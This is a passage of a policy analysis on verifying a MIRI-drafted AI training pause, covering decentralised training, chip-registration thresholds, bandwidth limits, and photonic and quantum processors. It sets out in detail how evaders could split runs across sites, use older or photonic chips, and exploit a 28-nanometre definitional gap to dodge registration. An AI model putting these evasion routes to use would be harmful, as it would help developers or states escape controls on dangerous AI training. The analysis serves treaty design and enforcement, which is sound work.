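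The ability to split a training run across sites is a strong objection to rules that apply to each data centre separately. Under MIRI's draft, all the chips used for one job are counted together, so splitting a run does not make it legal. Inspectors still have to find out which parts belong to the same run, and Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information about their customers.

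Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* (2025) reports that two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, thought fears about decentralized training were overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even one spread across several locations. Governments could watch those companies' chip purchases. Small sites would also need large new fibre connections, which are easy to notice.

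The argument in Transformer works well for a cap at the frontier but much less well for one at 10^24 FLOP. A run that size takes about 290 H100s for 100 days, which far more than a dozen organisations can afford. The point about fibre is also weaker now, because low-communication training methods need only a few gigabits per second. Transformer warns that reinforcement learning could change this conclusion.

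Kryś and colleagues agree with Heim and Pilz that control over chips still matters. Low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but a run needs at least as many as before. Companies with many chips can adopt the same methods, so they should stay ahead. Kryś and colleagues worry more about whether a run could be stopped. If a network had no central operator and replaced every machine that dropped out, a government might have nobody it could order to shut the run down.

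The public projects give mixed evidence on how easily such training could be stopped. Bittensor's participants restarted their training network after its founder left, so removing the leaders of such a project may not end it. Pluralis-8B, however, would have been easy to stop, because contributors needed credentials that Pluralis issued and had to renew regularly, and the run could not continue without the company's own machines. *Agora* points to further work meant to prevent any participant from ever assembling the complete model. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, a position paper, argues that decentralised training reduces the risks from frontier models. Even if it does, inspectors who seized a machine from such a network would have only a fragment of the model to examine.

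### What changes when the frontier stops

Epoch AI's reassuring conclusion depends on the frontier continuing to advance. Under a pause, decentralised runs only have to reach a fixed size, and Covenant-72B was already within a factor of about two of MIRI's cap. The table projects growth from Covenant-72B to three targets at each of the two growth rates.

| Target | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 20 times a year |
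|---|---|---|
| MIRI's cap, 10^24 FLOP | 6 months | 3 months |
| Folding@home's peak for 100 days, 2 × 10^25 | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

If decentralised runs grew fivefold a year, they would match the frontier in a little over four years if it stood still, but would never catch up if it grew equally fast. The ceiling based on Folding@home is one twenty-fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, so volunteers alone might never reach the frontier, but it is 20 times MIRI's cap. Even if spreading a run of that size over 10,000 sites left only 11 to 17 per cent of the computation useful, as in the earlier extrapolation, it would be equivalent to a run of 2 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP in one data centre, which is still above MIRI's cap.

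A pause would also make it much harder to assemble such a network. Organisers could no longer openly recruit and pay strangers for a forbidden run, and new chips would be registered at the factory. Many current contributors may be using servers in data centres rather than chips at home, since the typical machine in Pluralis-8B had about 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a home computer. Inspectors could check those servers through the companies that own them.

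On the other hand, well-funded developers ignore these methods today mainly because training in their own large data centres works better, and a pause would take away that option.

The difficulty of recruiting contributors would not limit a state that already has hidden chips. With 10,000 unregistered H100s, it would have more than 30 times the computing speed of the chips that contributed to Covenant-72B in an average round. Even at that run's low utilisation, it could reach MIRI's cap within days.

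## Choosing which groups of chips must be registered

How early inspectors learn of hidden chips depends partly on the threshold above which owners must register a group of chips. If the threshold is too high, an evader can do a lot of training below it. If it is too low, universities, small firms and hobbyists become offenders, and inspectors spend their time on them. The agreement must also define when several chips count as one group.

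### How large a group may stay unregistered

The limit depends on the training cap and on how long an undeclared group should need to reach it:

chips = cap ÷ (speed × utilisation × time)

At the 8-bit speed and 50 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take two years to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit in their draft at 16 H100s, and they also had practical reasons for it. Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, and a few old gaming consoles would not exceed the limit. A hobbyist with 16 H100s would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the approval requirement starts, so small experiments would not break the rules by accident. A lower limit would also mean having to find smaller groups of chips, which are harder to find.

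They nevertheless mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision. Halving the limit would double the time a single group needs to reach the computation limits, to four years for the training cap and about five months for the 10^23 FLOP limit on improving older models. Better algorithms are another reason to lower it. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, the group size that inspectors have to watch would fall just as fast, from 16 to 8 in under eight months and to less than 2 in two years. But eight H100s fill one standard server, so a limit of 8 would cover every laboratory that owns two such servers. The Director-General could make the change provisionally, as with the FLOP thresholds.

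A limit of 16 chips is already lower than inspectors can enforce with confidence. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test-ban treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were difficult to detect. Following that precedent would mean allowing unregistered groups of perhaps 1,000 chips, but 1,000 H100s would reach the training cap in 12 days. A year before the draft, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, left open whether to monitor data centres above 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they expected distributed training to lower the threshold. If a run needed 100,000 chips, a government could split it across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each and easily accept a 30 per cent penalty for doing so.

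The United States once set a far higher threshold. Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report any group of machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Because the order did not specify a number format, this threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, 50,000 at 8-bit, or 25,000 using NVIDIA's advertised speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) excluded sparsity, raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before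 the rule became final.

The order's different purpose explains most of the gap. It was meant to gather information about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, the smallest group of chips it covered would take about 29 days to perform that many operations and seven hours to reach MIRI's cap.

### What makes several chips one group

The MIRI draft treats several chips as one group if they share a location, have fast links between their servers, or work on the same job. It then adds up their speeds.

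The draft measures a chip's speed by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 in 8-bit, so the choice of format makes no difference, which removes the ambiguity in the American order. Scher and colleagues left out memory because they considered it less important than speed. They also avoided a fixed list of AI chips because no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced processors. Instead, owners must declare any group of chips that is fast enough and that they could set up to train or run AI.

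Location is the easiest connection between chips to check, but "location" needs a definition. The draft gives three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as one example of a covered group. Read literally, the rule would also cover three firms that rent offices in one tower and own a server each, even if none of them knows about the others. Adding a test of common ownership would exempt these firms, but it would also give owners a reason to divide their chips among subsidiaries. A drafter could instead make whoever runs the building's server rooms responsible for counting the chips.

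The link speed threshold, which applies to the combined speed of all connections between servers, was meant to separate data centres from everyone else. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because AI servers use faster links and almost no home or office has a connection that fast. Developers generally thought ordinary internet connections were too slow for training. Low-communication training has proved that assumption wrong, and lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 1 gigabit per second would cover many homes and offices with fibre, and some distributed runs would still need less than that.

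### Forbidden but hard to prove

The draft covers distributed training and forbids owners to break up a group to avoid registration or to rotate chips between sites. But as the MIRI Technical Governance Team puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". A small group of chips is lawful by itself, so an inspector who finds one must connect it to other groups elsewhere to prove a violation, and the owner can deny any connection.

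Rahman's 2026 simulation for MIRI found that scattered sites, each below the registration limit, could together exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, though at a higher cost than a single data centre. A ban on linking small groups of chips will do little to deter someone who expects that nobody could prove the link. The registration rule therefore needs a test that an inspector can apply at one site, without knowing what the chips are doing or who else is involved. An inspector can count the chips and use their model numbers to look up their memory and speed.

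### Counting memory as well as speed

Rahman's proposed fix uses this second number. Owners would have to register any group of chips that is faster than 16 H100s or whose AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI's team has since added the change to its definition.

In low-communication training, each site normally has to hold the whole model, so adding sites adds computation but does not make room for a larger model. Under the speed limit alone, an evader could fit a larger model on each site by using older chips. The larger version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of the speed, so a group of A100s just under the limit has over three times the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman calculates that the amendment reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

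A developer with a lot of computation but a small model can use the extra computation only by training on more text, with diminishing returns. A common rule of thumb puts the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. For 10^25 FLOP, that means a model of about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. If the model can have only 91 billion parameters, the same computation can train it on 18 trillion tokens, ten times the recommended number per parameter. In Rahman's model, a mismatch of that size wastes nearly half the computation. Rahman concedes that the penalty is too harsh for milder mismatches, since developers often choose a smaller model to make it cheaper to run. The evader could instead divide the model among several sites, but that loses quality in a different way and requires many more sites.

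The amendment barely hinders training runs at MIRI's cap, because the best model size at that scale is only about 90 billion parameters. It is useful only against runs well above the cap.

For those larger runs, Rahman estimates that an evader would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. Rahman's paper also estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more, while the team wrote in a blog post a month earlier that the change would nearly double the cost of frontier-scale runs. Both could be right, because a small model is a greater handicap in a larger run, but the post does not show the calculation. The team also described the loophole as closed in the post, whereas Rahman is more careful in the paper and claims only that evasion becomes expensive and complicated. A government that wanted a forbidden model would probably pay 50 per cent more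 for it. The extra sites are the greater obstacle, since each needs premises, equipment and people who might talk.

These estimates are extrapolated far beyond anything researchers have tested. Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The results are least certain for models divided among sites, where more cautious assumptions roughly halve the useful computation in one large case. The amendment pushes evaders towards that arrangement, so its effect could be considerably larger or smaller than estimated. The estimated penalty for small models could also be too high or too low, because it relies on a scaling law from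 runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Sorting real hardware

The table applies both definitions to groups that an inspector might find, assuming that each stands alone in its building.

| Group | Speed (H100-equivalents) | Memory (gigabytes) | Register under the original definition? | Register under the amended one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 8 | 640 | No | No |
| One server with eight B200s | 18 | 1,440 | Yes | Yes |
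| One server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips | 10.6 | 1,536 | No | Yes |
| Three servers with eight H100s each | 24 | 1,920 | Yes | Yes |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack, with 72 chips | 164 | 13,824 | Yes | Yes |
| A room with 24 A100s of 80 gigabytes each | 7.6 | 1,920 | No | Yes |

Whether an eight-chip server needs registration depends on who made its chips and when. Two H100 servers in one building total exactly 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes. Both definitions apply only above those figures, so neither covers the pair. If the owner of the three H100 servers moved them to three different towns, each would look like the first row. They would still be a covered group if they trained one model together, but the inspector would again have to prove a connection.

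Rahman expects the amendment to burden few people, since workstations and H100 servers are far below the memory limit. The examples of the MI300X server and the room of A100s suggest a somewhat larger burden. Many university clusters are about the size of that room, and their owners would have to register hardware with less computing speed than a single H100 server. In practice, the amendment also lowers the speed limit for chips with a lot of memory. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an owner could keep only nine of them unregistered, which is nearly as strict as a general limit of 8.

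The definition also needs to specify which kind of memory counts. The amended version refers to "accelerator memory", but the post that introduces it refers to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards lack. Fifty-four RTX 4090 cards have 1,296 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory and the speed of about nine H100s. They would need registration under the definition's literal wording but not under the post's explanation. Counting only high-bandwidth memory would fit Rahman's wish to exempt film studios' rendering farms, but gaming cards can help train a language model, as they did with Pluralis-8B. One sentence in Rahman's paper also sets the registration threshold at 4,000 gigabytes, apparently by mistake, since the proposal itself sets it at 1,280.

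Regulators already check more than speed when they assess individual chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports of the H200 and similar chips to China. Exporters must have an independent American laboratory confirm the chips' speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. Regulators enforcing a pause could use these certified figures in their register. But adding up memory across a group would be new, because Rahman found that every earlier reporting threshold for groups of chips used computing speed alone.

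### Limiting the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest using bandwidth differently, to limit what chips can do in data centres that inspectors already know about. Operators would arrange the chips in "pods" of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The chips could then run models for users but could hardly train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and switches, and cameras would monitor the equipment between visits. Nobody would need to see the operator's code, data or model weights, which makes the idea attractive to rivals who do not trust each other.

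Limiting how fast a pod can exchange data with the outside works because text is tiny compared with the updates that training exchanges. Scher and Thiergart give the example of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each pod of 128 H100s has to send about 131 gigabytes per second and receive the same amount. When answering questions, the same pod needs at most about 85 kilobytes of text per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. A limit anywhere between those two rates would allow inference but cripple ordinary training.

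Low-communication training removes most of the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference. Kryś and colleagues estimate that it cuts traffic between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. Scher and Thiergart allow for a factor of 10,000, which lowers the requirement for training to 13 megabytes per second, only about 150 times what inference needs. As an illustration, they suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which would make such a training run about 100 times slower. Loading the model onto the chips at that speed would take 75 days, so operators would need a switch that allows occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours.

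Their allowance has held up so far, since Covenant-72B reduced traffic about 4,400-fold with exchanges every 30 steps. But if the same compression worked with the 500 steps of the first DiLoCo experiments, the saving would reach about 73,000-fold, and the suggested limit would slow training about 14-fold instead of 100-fold. Savings from different methods do not always combine fully, but a limit fixed in the treaty's text would rely on research not reducing traffic much further. The Technical Body would need the power to lower the limit, though the limit cannot go much below what inference requires.

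Reinforcement learning is harder to stop this way because most of its computation can go into generating text, which is possible even over slow links. Conversely, the limit may block legitimate output from models that produce images or video.

Scher and Thiergart think operators could install the equipment within two years, including on existing chips. They could remove it about as easily, so a country that left the agreement would soon regain its training capacity. The limits also do not affect chips that inspectors have not found. Rahman considered capping the internet connections of possible hidden sites but rejected the idea because there are too many broadband customers to audit. A cap low enough to matter would also slow everyone's internet far below today's speeds, and low-communication training could adapt to much of the lost speed.

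## Assessing photonic, quantum and other unconventional processors

Limits on speed, memory and links work only if inspectors recognise an AI processor when they find one. Companies and universities are building processors that compute with light, with quantum states or inside memory. A register designed for GPUs could undercount these processors or leave them out. New factories could also make ordinary AI chips that are never registered.

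### Five questions for any new processor

An assessor can compare very different machines by asking the same questions about each:

1. Can it train models, or only run them? Running existing models stays legal, so a processor that can do nothing else is less dangerous. It could still produce the attempts in reinforcement learning, which took four-fifths of the computation in INTELLECT-2.
2. What does a FLOP count mean on it? Some of these machines do no arithmetic on separate numbers, so the count depends on a convention.
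3. How many H100-equivalents is it? MIRI's draft requires registration above 16, and a run at its training cap takes about 290 for 100 days.
4. Does it depend on the supply chain that inspectors would monitor, above all advanced chip factories and high-bandwidth memory?
5. How soon could it exist in quantity? A laboratory device matters little until someone can make hundreds or thousands of them.

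### How light multiplies a matrix

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

A photonic processor represents each input as the brightness of a light beam. Each beam passes through an element that lets through a fraction of the light equal to the weight, and a detector adds up the beams for each output. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the detector receives 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. A grid with N inputs and N outputs performs N² multiplications each time light crosses it. Brightness cannot be negative, so the processor usually represents negative values by measuring two outputs and subtracting one from the other.

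*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes the main ways of building the grid. The most common element is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits a beam in two, slightly delays one half and recombines them. The delay determines how much light leaves by each exit, which sets the weight. Other designs use tiny rings that each filter one colour, or materials that absorb an adjustable share of the light. Beams of different colours can cross the same grid without disturbing each other, so one grid can process several sets of inputs at once.

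### What holds photonic processors back

The multiplication is fast and uses little energy, but the data start and end in electronic form. Every input needs a converter and a modulator, and every output needs a detector and another converter. Patel and Singh find that these parts use most of the energy and space. An N by N grid performs N² multiplications for 2N conversions, or N/2 multiplications per conversion. A 16 by 16 grid therefore performs 8 per conversion and a 128 by 128 grid performs 64, so designers want large grids.

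Optics limits how large the grids can get. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues calculated the limits for three designs, including their electronics, in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025). In an N-by-N grid of absorbers, only 1/N² of the light from an input reaches any one output, or a ten-thousandth when N is 100. A design with rings needs a separate colour for each input, and the colours must be spaced in frequency by about ten times the data rate. At 10 billion values a second, 100 inputs would need a band 10 terahertz wide, but the usual telecommunications band spans only 4. Meshes of interferometers scale best, although they lose light at every step and small manufacturing errors add up.

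Precision is also a problem, because brightness varies continuously and always contains noise. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume a signal 50 times stronger than the noise just to match a digital system with 4-bit weights. Running a photonic processor faster makes the problem worse. Kovaios, Roumpos and colleagues (2026), in *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core*, classified flowers from a small standard data set with 93.3 per cent accuracy at moderate speeds, but only 83.3 per cent when they doubled the data rate to its maximum.

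Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies nonlinear functions. Optical hardware computes these poorly, so most designs convert the signal back to electronic form for each one.

Finally, nobody has a practical optical memory. A photonic processor has to fetch its weights from ordinary electronic memory, and reading from separate memory chips takes roughly a thousand times as much energy as one arithmetic operation. A layer in Covenant-72B can have a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights. A photonic processor with a 128 by 128 grid would have to split that matrix into 4,096 blocks and load new weights for each. The need for electronic memory helps inspectors, because anyone training a large model on photonic processors would still need a lot of fast memory, and two or three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

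### Lightmatter's processor in H100-equivalents

The most complete photonic AI processor so far is the one the American company Lightmatter presented in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a package of six chips with 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components, each of which needs its own circuit to stay stable as the temperature changes. Four of the chips are 128-by-128 photonic cores. Each pass through all four takes 4 × 128 × 128 multiplications and as many additions, or 131,072 operations. The stated speed of 65.5 trillion operations a second therefore implies 500 million passes a second.

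Sources differ on how much of this work the light does. The review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes the cores as networks of interferometers. But Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues write that light only distributes the inputs, while electronics applies the weights and adds up the results. If they are right, this device is more like an ordinary chip with optical wiring than its name suggests.

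To get enough precision, Lightmatter groups numbers into blocks that share one scale factor, set by the largest number in the block. The analogue circuit then handles only values within a fixed range. Before converting a result back to digital form, the processor amplifies it so that small differences survive the rounding, and afterwards divides by the same amount. Lightmatter counts the operations as 16-bit, which gives

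65.5 ÷ 990 ≈ 0.066 H100-equivalents.

About fifteen of these processors therefore equal one H100. The formula in MIRI's draft uses the bit width of the multiplication's inputs. If the analogue circuit actually receives 8-bit values, each processor counts as only 0.033 of an H100, so an assessor should ask for the resolution of the converters as well as the name of the number format.

At the higher figure, 242 processors would exceed the registration limit. Lightmatter shows a rack of eight servers that hold up to eight processors each, so 242 would fill fewer than four racks. Reaching the training cap in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 4,400 processors, if they could train a model at all. They would also use more electricity than H100s for the same training. Each processor draws about 80 watts, including its lasers, and performs 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt,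 about the same as an A100 from 2020 and a little over half as many as an H100.

Published comparisons of photonic processors with GPUs can be badly wrong. heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* quotes Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher in Jena, who calculated that the processor is three times as fast as an A100 and comparable to an H100. Its stated speed is about a fifth of an A100's. Chemnitz may have been comparing the delay before a single result. A table in the 2025 review gives the processor's efficiency as 65.5 trillion operations per second per watt, about eighty times too high, although the review's text gives the correct speed and power. An assessor who relied on the table would wrongly conclude that photonic chips were far more efficient than GPUs.

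The processor has run image classifiers, a small language model and a program that plays Atari games. Lightmatter says the processor's accuracy approaches that of 32-bit digital systems. According to heise online, it reached 90 per cent of a conventional processor's accuracy on images but just under 30 per cent on natural-language questions, and Chemnitz complained that the company had not disclosed enough for outsiders to judge the design fully.

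The team thinks it could fit 512 by 512 units on one chip (Dumé 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). Four such chips at the same rate would perform about 1,050 trillion operations a second, slightly more than an H100. But Lightmatter now says it is fully committed to a different product, optical links between conventional chips. Patel and Singh see the same shift at other companies. For the next few years, photonic technology is more likely to help a pause's inspectors or evaders by connecting GPUs than by replacing them.

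### Reading claims about speed

Most photonic devices are further from practical use than Lightmatter's, even those with higher reported speeds. *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) reports 262 trillion operations a second, four times Lightmatter's figure, for a device tested on recognising handwritten digits and detecting attacks on computer networks. At 8-bit precision, that speed would equal 0.13 H100s. *Fully multiplexed photonic tensor computing* (2026) projects that the design of another digit-recognising chip could support 69 trillion operations a second.

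The counting convention can also double a result. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates a peak of 51.2 trillion operations a second for a 16-by-16 grid whose inputs change 50 billion times a second, but 16 × 16 × 2 × 50 billion is only 25.6 trillion. The higher figure apparently counts two colours of light separately, although the device needs both to represent one positive or negative number. The core equals 0.026 H100s by the higher count and 0.013 by the lower.

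The German company Q.ANT presents a harder case. In November 2026 it ran a language model on an AMD GPU together with its own photonic processor, the NPU Gen 2+. The photonic processor used light to perform a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. The transform replaced one of the model's attention layers, which relate words to each other. According to the company's announcement, *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (Photonics Online), the processor does the whole transform in a single operation.

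A Fourier transform of 1,024 values takes about 8.4 million ordinary operations as a matrix multiplication, but only about 51,000 with the standard fast method on a digital computer. A company could honestly quote either number for one pass of light through its processor, though they differ by a factor of 160. The lower count is more sensible for a register because it measures the digital work that the device saves. But if a transform that needs less computation can replace attention without making the model worse, the saving is an algorithmic gain that would also help GPUs.

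Q.ANT has not yet shown that its processor gives an advantage. *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that the announcement includes no comparison of speed or energy use. Q.ANT plans to sell combined systems in the second half of 2027, so assessors may soon be able to test one.

### Training with light

Training is harder than running a model because it uses each weight matrix in three ways. For a layer with weights W, inputs x and output errors δ, the computer has to calculate

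- Wx, the layer's output before its nonlinear step;
- Wᵀδ, which passes the errors back to the previous layer;
- δxᵀ, which determines how to change each weight.

Errors can be positive or negative and are often small, so noise does more damage in training than in running a finished model. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), another review, finds that developers still mostly train photonic networks on digital computers and then transfer the weights to the photonic chip. An evader who worked this way would need conventional AI chips for training, which is the part the pause forbids.

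Several groups have started to train on the device itself. Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025), of Nokia Bell Labs, built what they describe in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* as the first photonic chip to carry out the complete backpropagation method. Their network had only 24 weights, with two inputs, eight neurons in the middle layer and one output, and a microcontroller still calculated the last nonlinear step and the error. The chip learned to compensate for its own manufacturing defects, which digital training cannot easily do. The researchers call a general photonic processor that could compete with GPUs a distant goal.

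Ren and colleagues went further in September 2026, using their 16 by 16 core for all three kinds of multiplication while training a small network to separate two groups of points. After 80 passes through 200 examples, the network classified 94 per cent correctly. They also used the core to run BERT-mini, a small language model that they had not trained with light, by processing its matrices block by block. It sorted news articles with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.0 per cent on a digital computer. Each multiplication was accurate to about 8 bits and stayed so over 60 repeated cycles. This is encouraging for training, but a run at MIRI's cap involves many thousands of steps.

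In another approach, the computer nudges all the weights at random, measures whether the result improves, and keeps the useful changes, so no errors have to be sent back through the chip. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) found that the signal from such a nudge was about 2 per cent as large as the noise. If the noise is random, a team would have to average some 2,000 measurements to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Training from random weights was effectively a random walk, so the researchers first trained the network on A100s for 4.7 hours and used the photonic method only for fine-tuning.

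Photonic hardware is still very far from supporting a dangerous training run. The best model size at MIRI's cap is about 90 billion parameters, nearly four billion times as many as in the network of Ashtiani and colleagues. The small size of photonic grids might not by itself prevent faster progress, since a small grid can process a large matrix block by block. But *Toward Large-Scale Photonics-Empowered AI Systems* (2026), by researchers who want to build such systems, says a clear path to them remains elusive.

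### The 28-nanometre gap

A gap in the wording of MIRI's draft could exempt photonic chips from registration. Scher and colleagues define advanced computer chips as integrated circuits made with a process at least as fine as 28 nanometres. They define AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI, but add that AI chips are a subset of advanced computer chips. A chip made with a coarser process therefore cannot be an AI chip, however fast it is. The registration limit applies only to groups of AI chips, so someone who owned a thousand of these coarser processors would not have to register them.

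For electronic chips, the line makes sense, since smaller transistors are faster and use less power. Photonic chips gain much less from fine manufacturing, because they usually use light with a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometres, guided by channels hundreds of nanometres wide. A factory with old equipment can make these channels.

The processes behind existing devices show how uneven the rule's coverage would be.

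| Device | What is known of the process | Covered by the 28-nanometre definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | 12-nanometre electronic control chips under the photonic cores | Yes, through the control chips |
| An earlier Lightmatter design | 90-nanometre-class photonic core, 14-nanometre control chip | Yes, through the control chip |
| Ashtiani and colleagues | A standard silicon photonics factory | Cannot be settled from this description |
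| Ren and colleagues | Lithium niobate, shaped by photolithography and polishing | Probably not |
| A processor made entirely in GlobalFoundries' Fotonix process | Optics and electronics on one 45-nanometre chip | No |

The details of the earlier Lightmatter design come from SemiAnalysis' *GlobalFoundries Is A Leading-Edge Foundry Despite Claims Otherwise* and do not prove which process the company used for its 2025 photonic cores. Dumé reports that Lightmatter used standard chip-making techniques, which fits both 90-nanometre and 12-nanometre factories. Moyer's *GF Fotonix Unites CMOS, Photonics* describes the 45-nanometre process as mainly for data-centre communications, with computing as a further use. The Fotonix row is therefore a warning about a possible product.

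The draft currently covers the best photonic processors because they need fine electronics beside them. That coverage depends on engineering choices that could change, and it requires an inspector to look inside the package.

The draft also says that AI chips may include hardware designed for something else, if it can be effectively repurposed. This is a weak basis for covering optical devices. "Hardware" is a broader word than "chips", but the next sentence again limits AI chips to the advanced kind. The passage extends the definition to hardware designed for other purposes, such as graphics or communications, but not to hardware made by other manufacturing processes. The drafters' commentary supports a broader reading, since it says that any sufficiently fast group of chips that could be set up for AI should be monitored. If the drafters intend that reading, the binding text should state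 it explicitly.

The draft's limits on the size of training runs apply to any type of machine, because it defines a training run as any computational process that adjusts an AI's parameters. Its first article also forbids developing superintelligence by any means. The gap affects detection, because inspectors would have no register of these machines.

A drafter could close this gap by removing the statement that AI chips are a subset of advanced chips, and by defining an AI processor as any device that can perform a neural network's matrix operations above a minimum speed per device, whatever it is made of and however it is made. Without that minimum, the definition would cover every phone. It also needs a rule for counting the operations of analogue machines. A reasonable rule would count the operations that the best digital method needs for the same result, and take the number of bits from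 the input converters.

### What quantum computers could and could not speed up

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A group of n qubits can be in a combination of 2ⁿ states, each with its own weight, or amplitude. The machine manipulates all the amplitudes together, but a measurement returns only one of the states, as n ordinary bits. Useful algorithms make wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this for only some kinds of problem.

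Quantum computers might speed up two kinds of learning methods. Some methods solve large systems of linear equations, and a quantum algorithm that Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published in 2009 can do this exponentially faster than ordinary methods. Others search many possibilities for a good one, which a quantum computer can do in roughly the square root of the usual number of attempts. Developers train today's large language models differently, through a long series of matrix multiplications and small corrections.

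In *Read the fine print* (2015), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out four conditions for the speed-up in solving equations. The machine must be able to load the data quickly. It must also be able to apply the matrix efficiently, for instance because most entries are zero. The equations must not be too sensitive to small errors. And the user must need only a summary of the solution, because reading out all of it would cancel the gain.

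Getting data into and out of a quantum computer is a serious obstacle for AI. A machine that took in one token every microsecond would need 197 days just to receive the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a run at MIRI's cap. A special quantum memory could make all the data available at once, but its hardware would have to grow in proportion to the data, and nobody has built one at a useful scale. Reading out a trained model would also be slow, because although 34 qubits have enough amplitudes to represent 10 billion parameters, each measurement returns only 34 bits. Extracting the whole model would take billions of repetitions.

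Some promised exponential speed-ups from quantum computing have also disappeared. In 2018 Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm for recommending products to customers that nearly matches a quantum one. People had thought the quantum algorithm was exponentially faster than any ordinary algorithm. When both have similarly convenient access to the data, its advantage is at most polynomial, meaning that it doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Tang's method works for data with a few dominant patterns, such as groups of customers with similar tastes, and later work extended it to several other proposed quantum algorithms for machine learning.

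Quantum searches are limited by the machine's slow speed. Qubits make frequent errors, so a large calculation has to spread each reliable qubit over many physical ones and check them constantly. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush et al., 2021) calculates when a quantum computer would overtake an ordinary one despite this overhead. If the quantum computer needs M steps that each take time q, and the ordinary one needs M² steps that each take time c, they take equally long when M = q/c. At that point, both take q²/c.

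Suppose that a step consists of 1,000 reliable quantum operations of 100 microseconds each, so q is a tenth of a second, and that an ordinary processor takes a microsecond per step. The quantum computer catches up after 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. But an ordinary search can be divided among many processors. With a million in parallel, roughly the number in sixty H100s, the quantum computer catches up after about 320 years. Babbush and colleagues conclude that early error-corrected machines will gain nothing from square-root speed-ups. They are more hopeful about fourth-power speed-ups, with which the quantum computer would overtake the million processors after about eight minutes, but nobody knows of such a speed-up for training language models.

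A theorem proved in November 2026 rules out one more kind of exponential quantum advantage. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured it years earlier, and Aaronson explains the proof in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). The theorem concerns quantum algorithms that read parts of a long string of bits and then answer yes or no. For almost every string, an ordinary algorithm can closely estimate how likely the quantum one is to answer yes, using at most polynomially more reads. Quantum algorithms therefore cannot answer such questions about typical random data with exponentially fewer reads.

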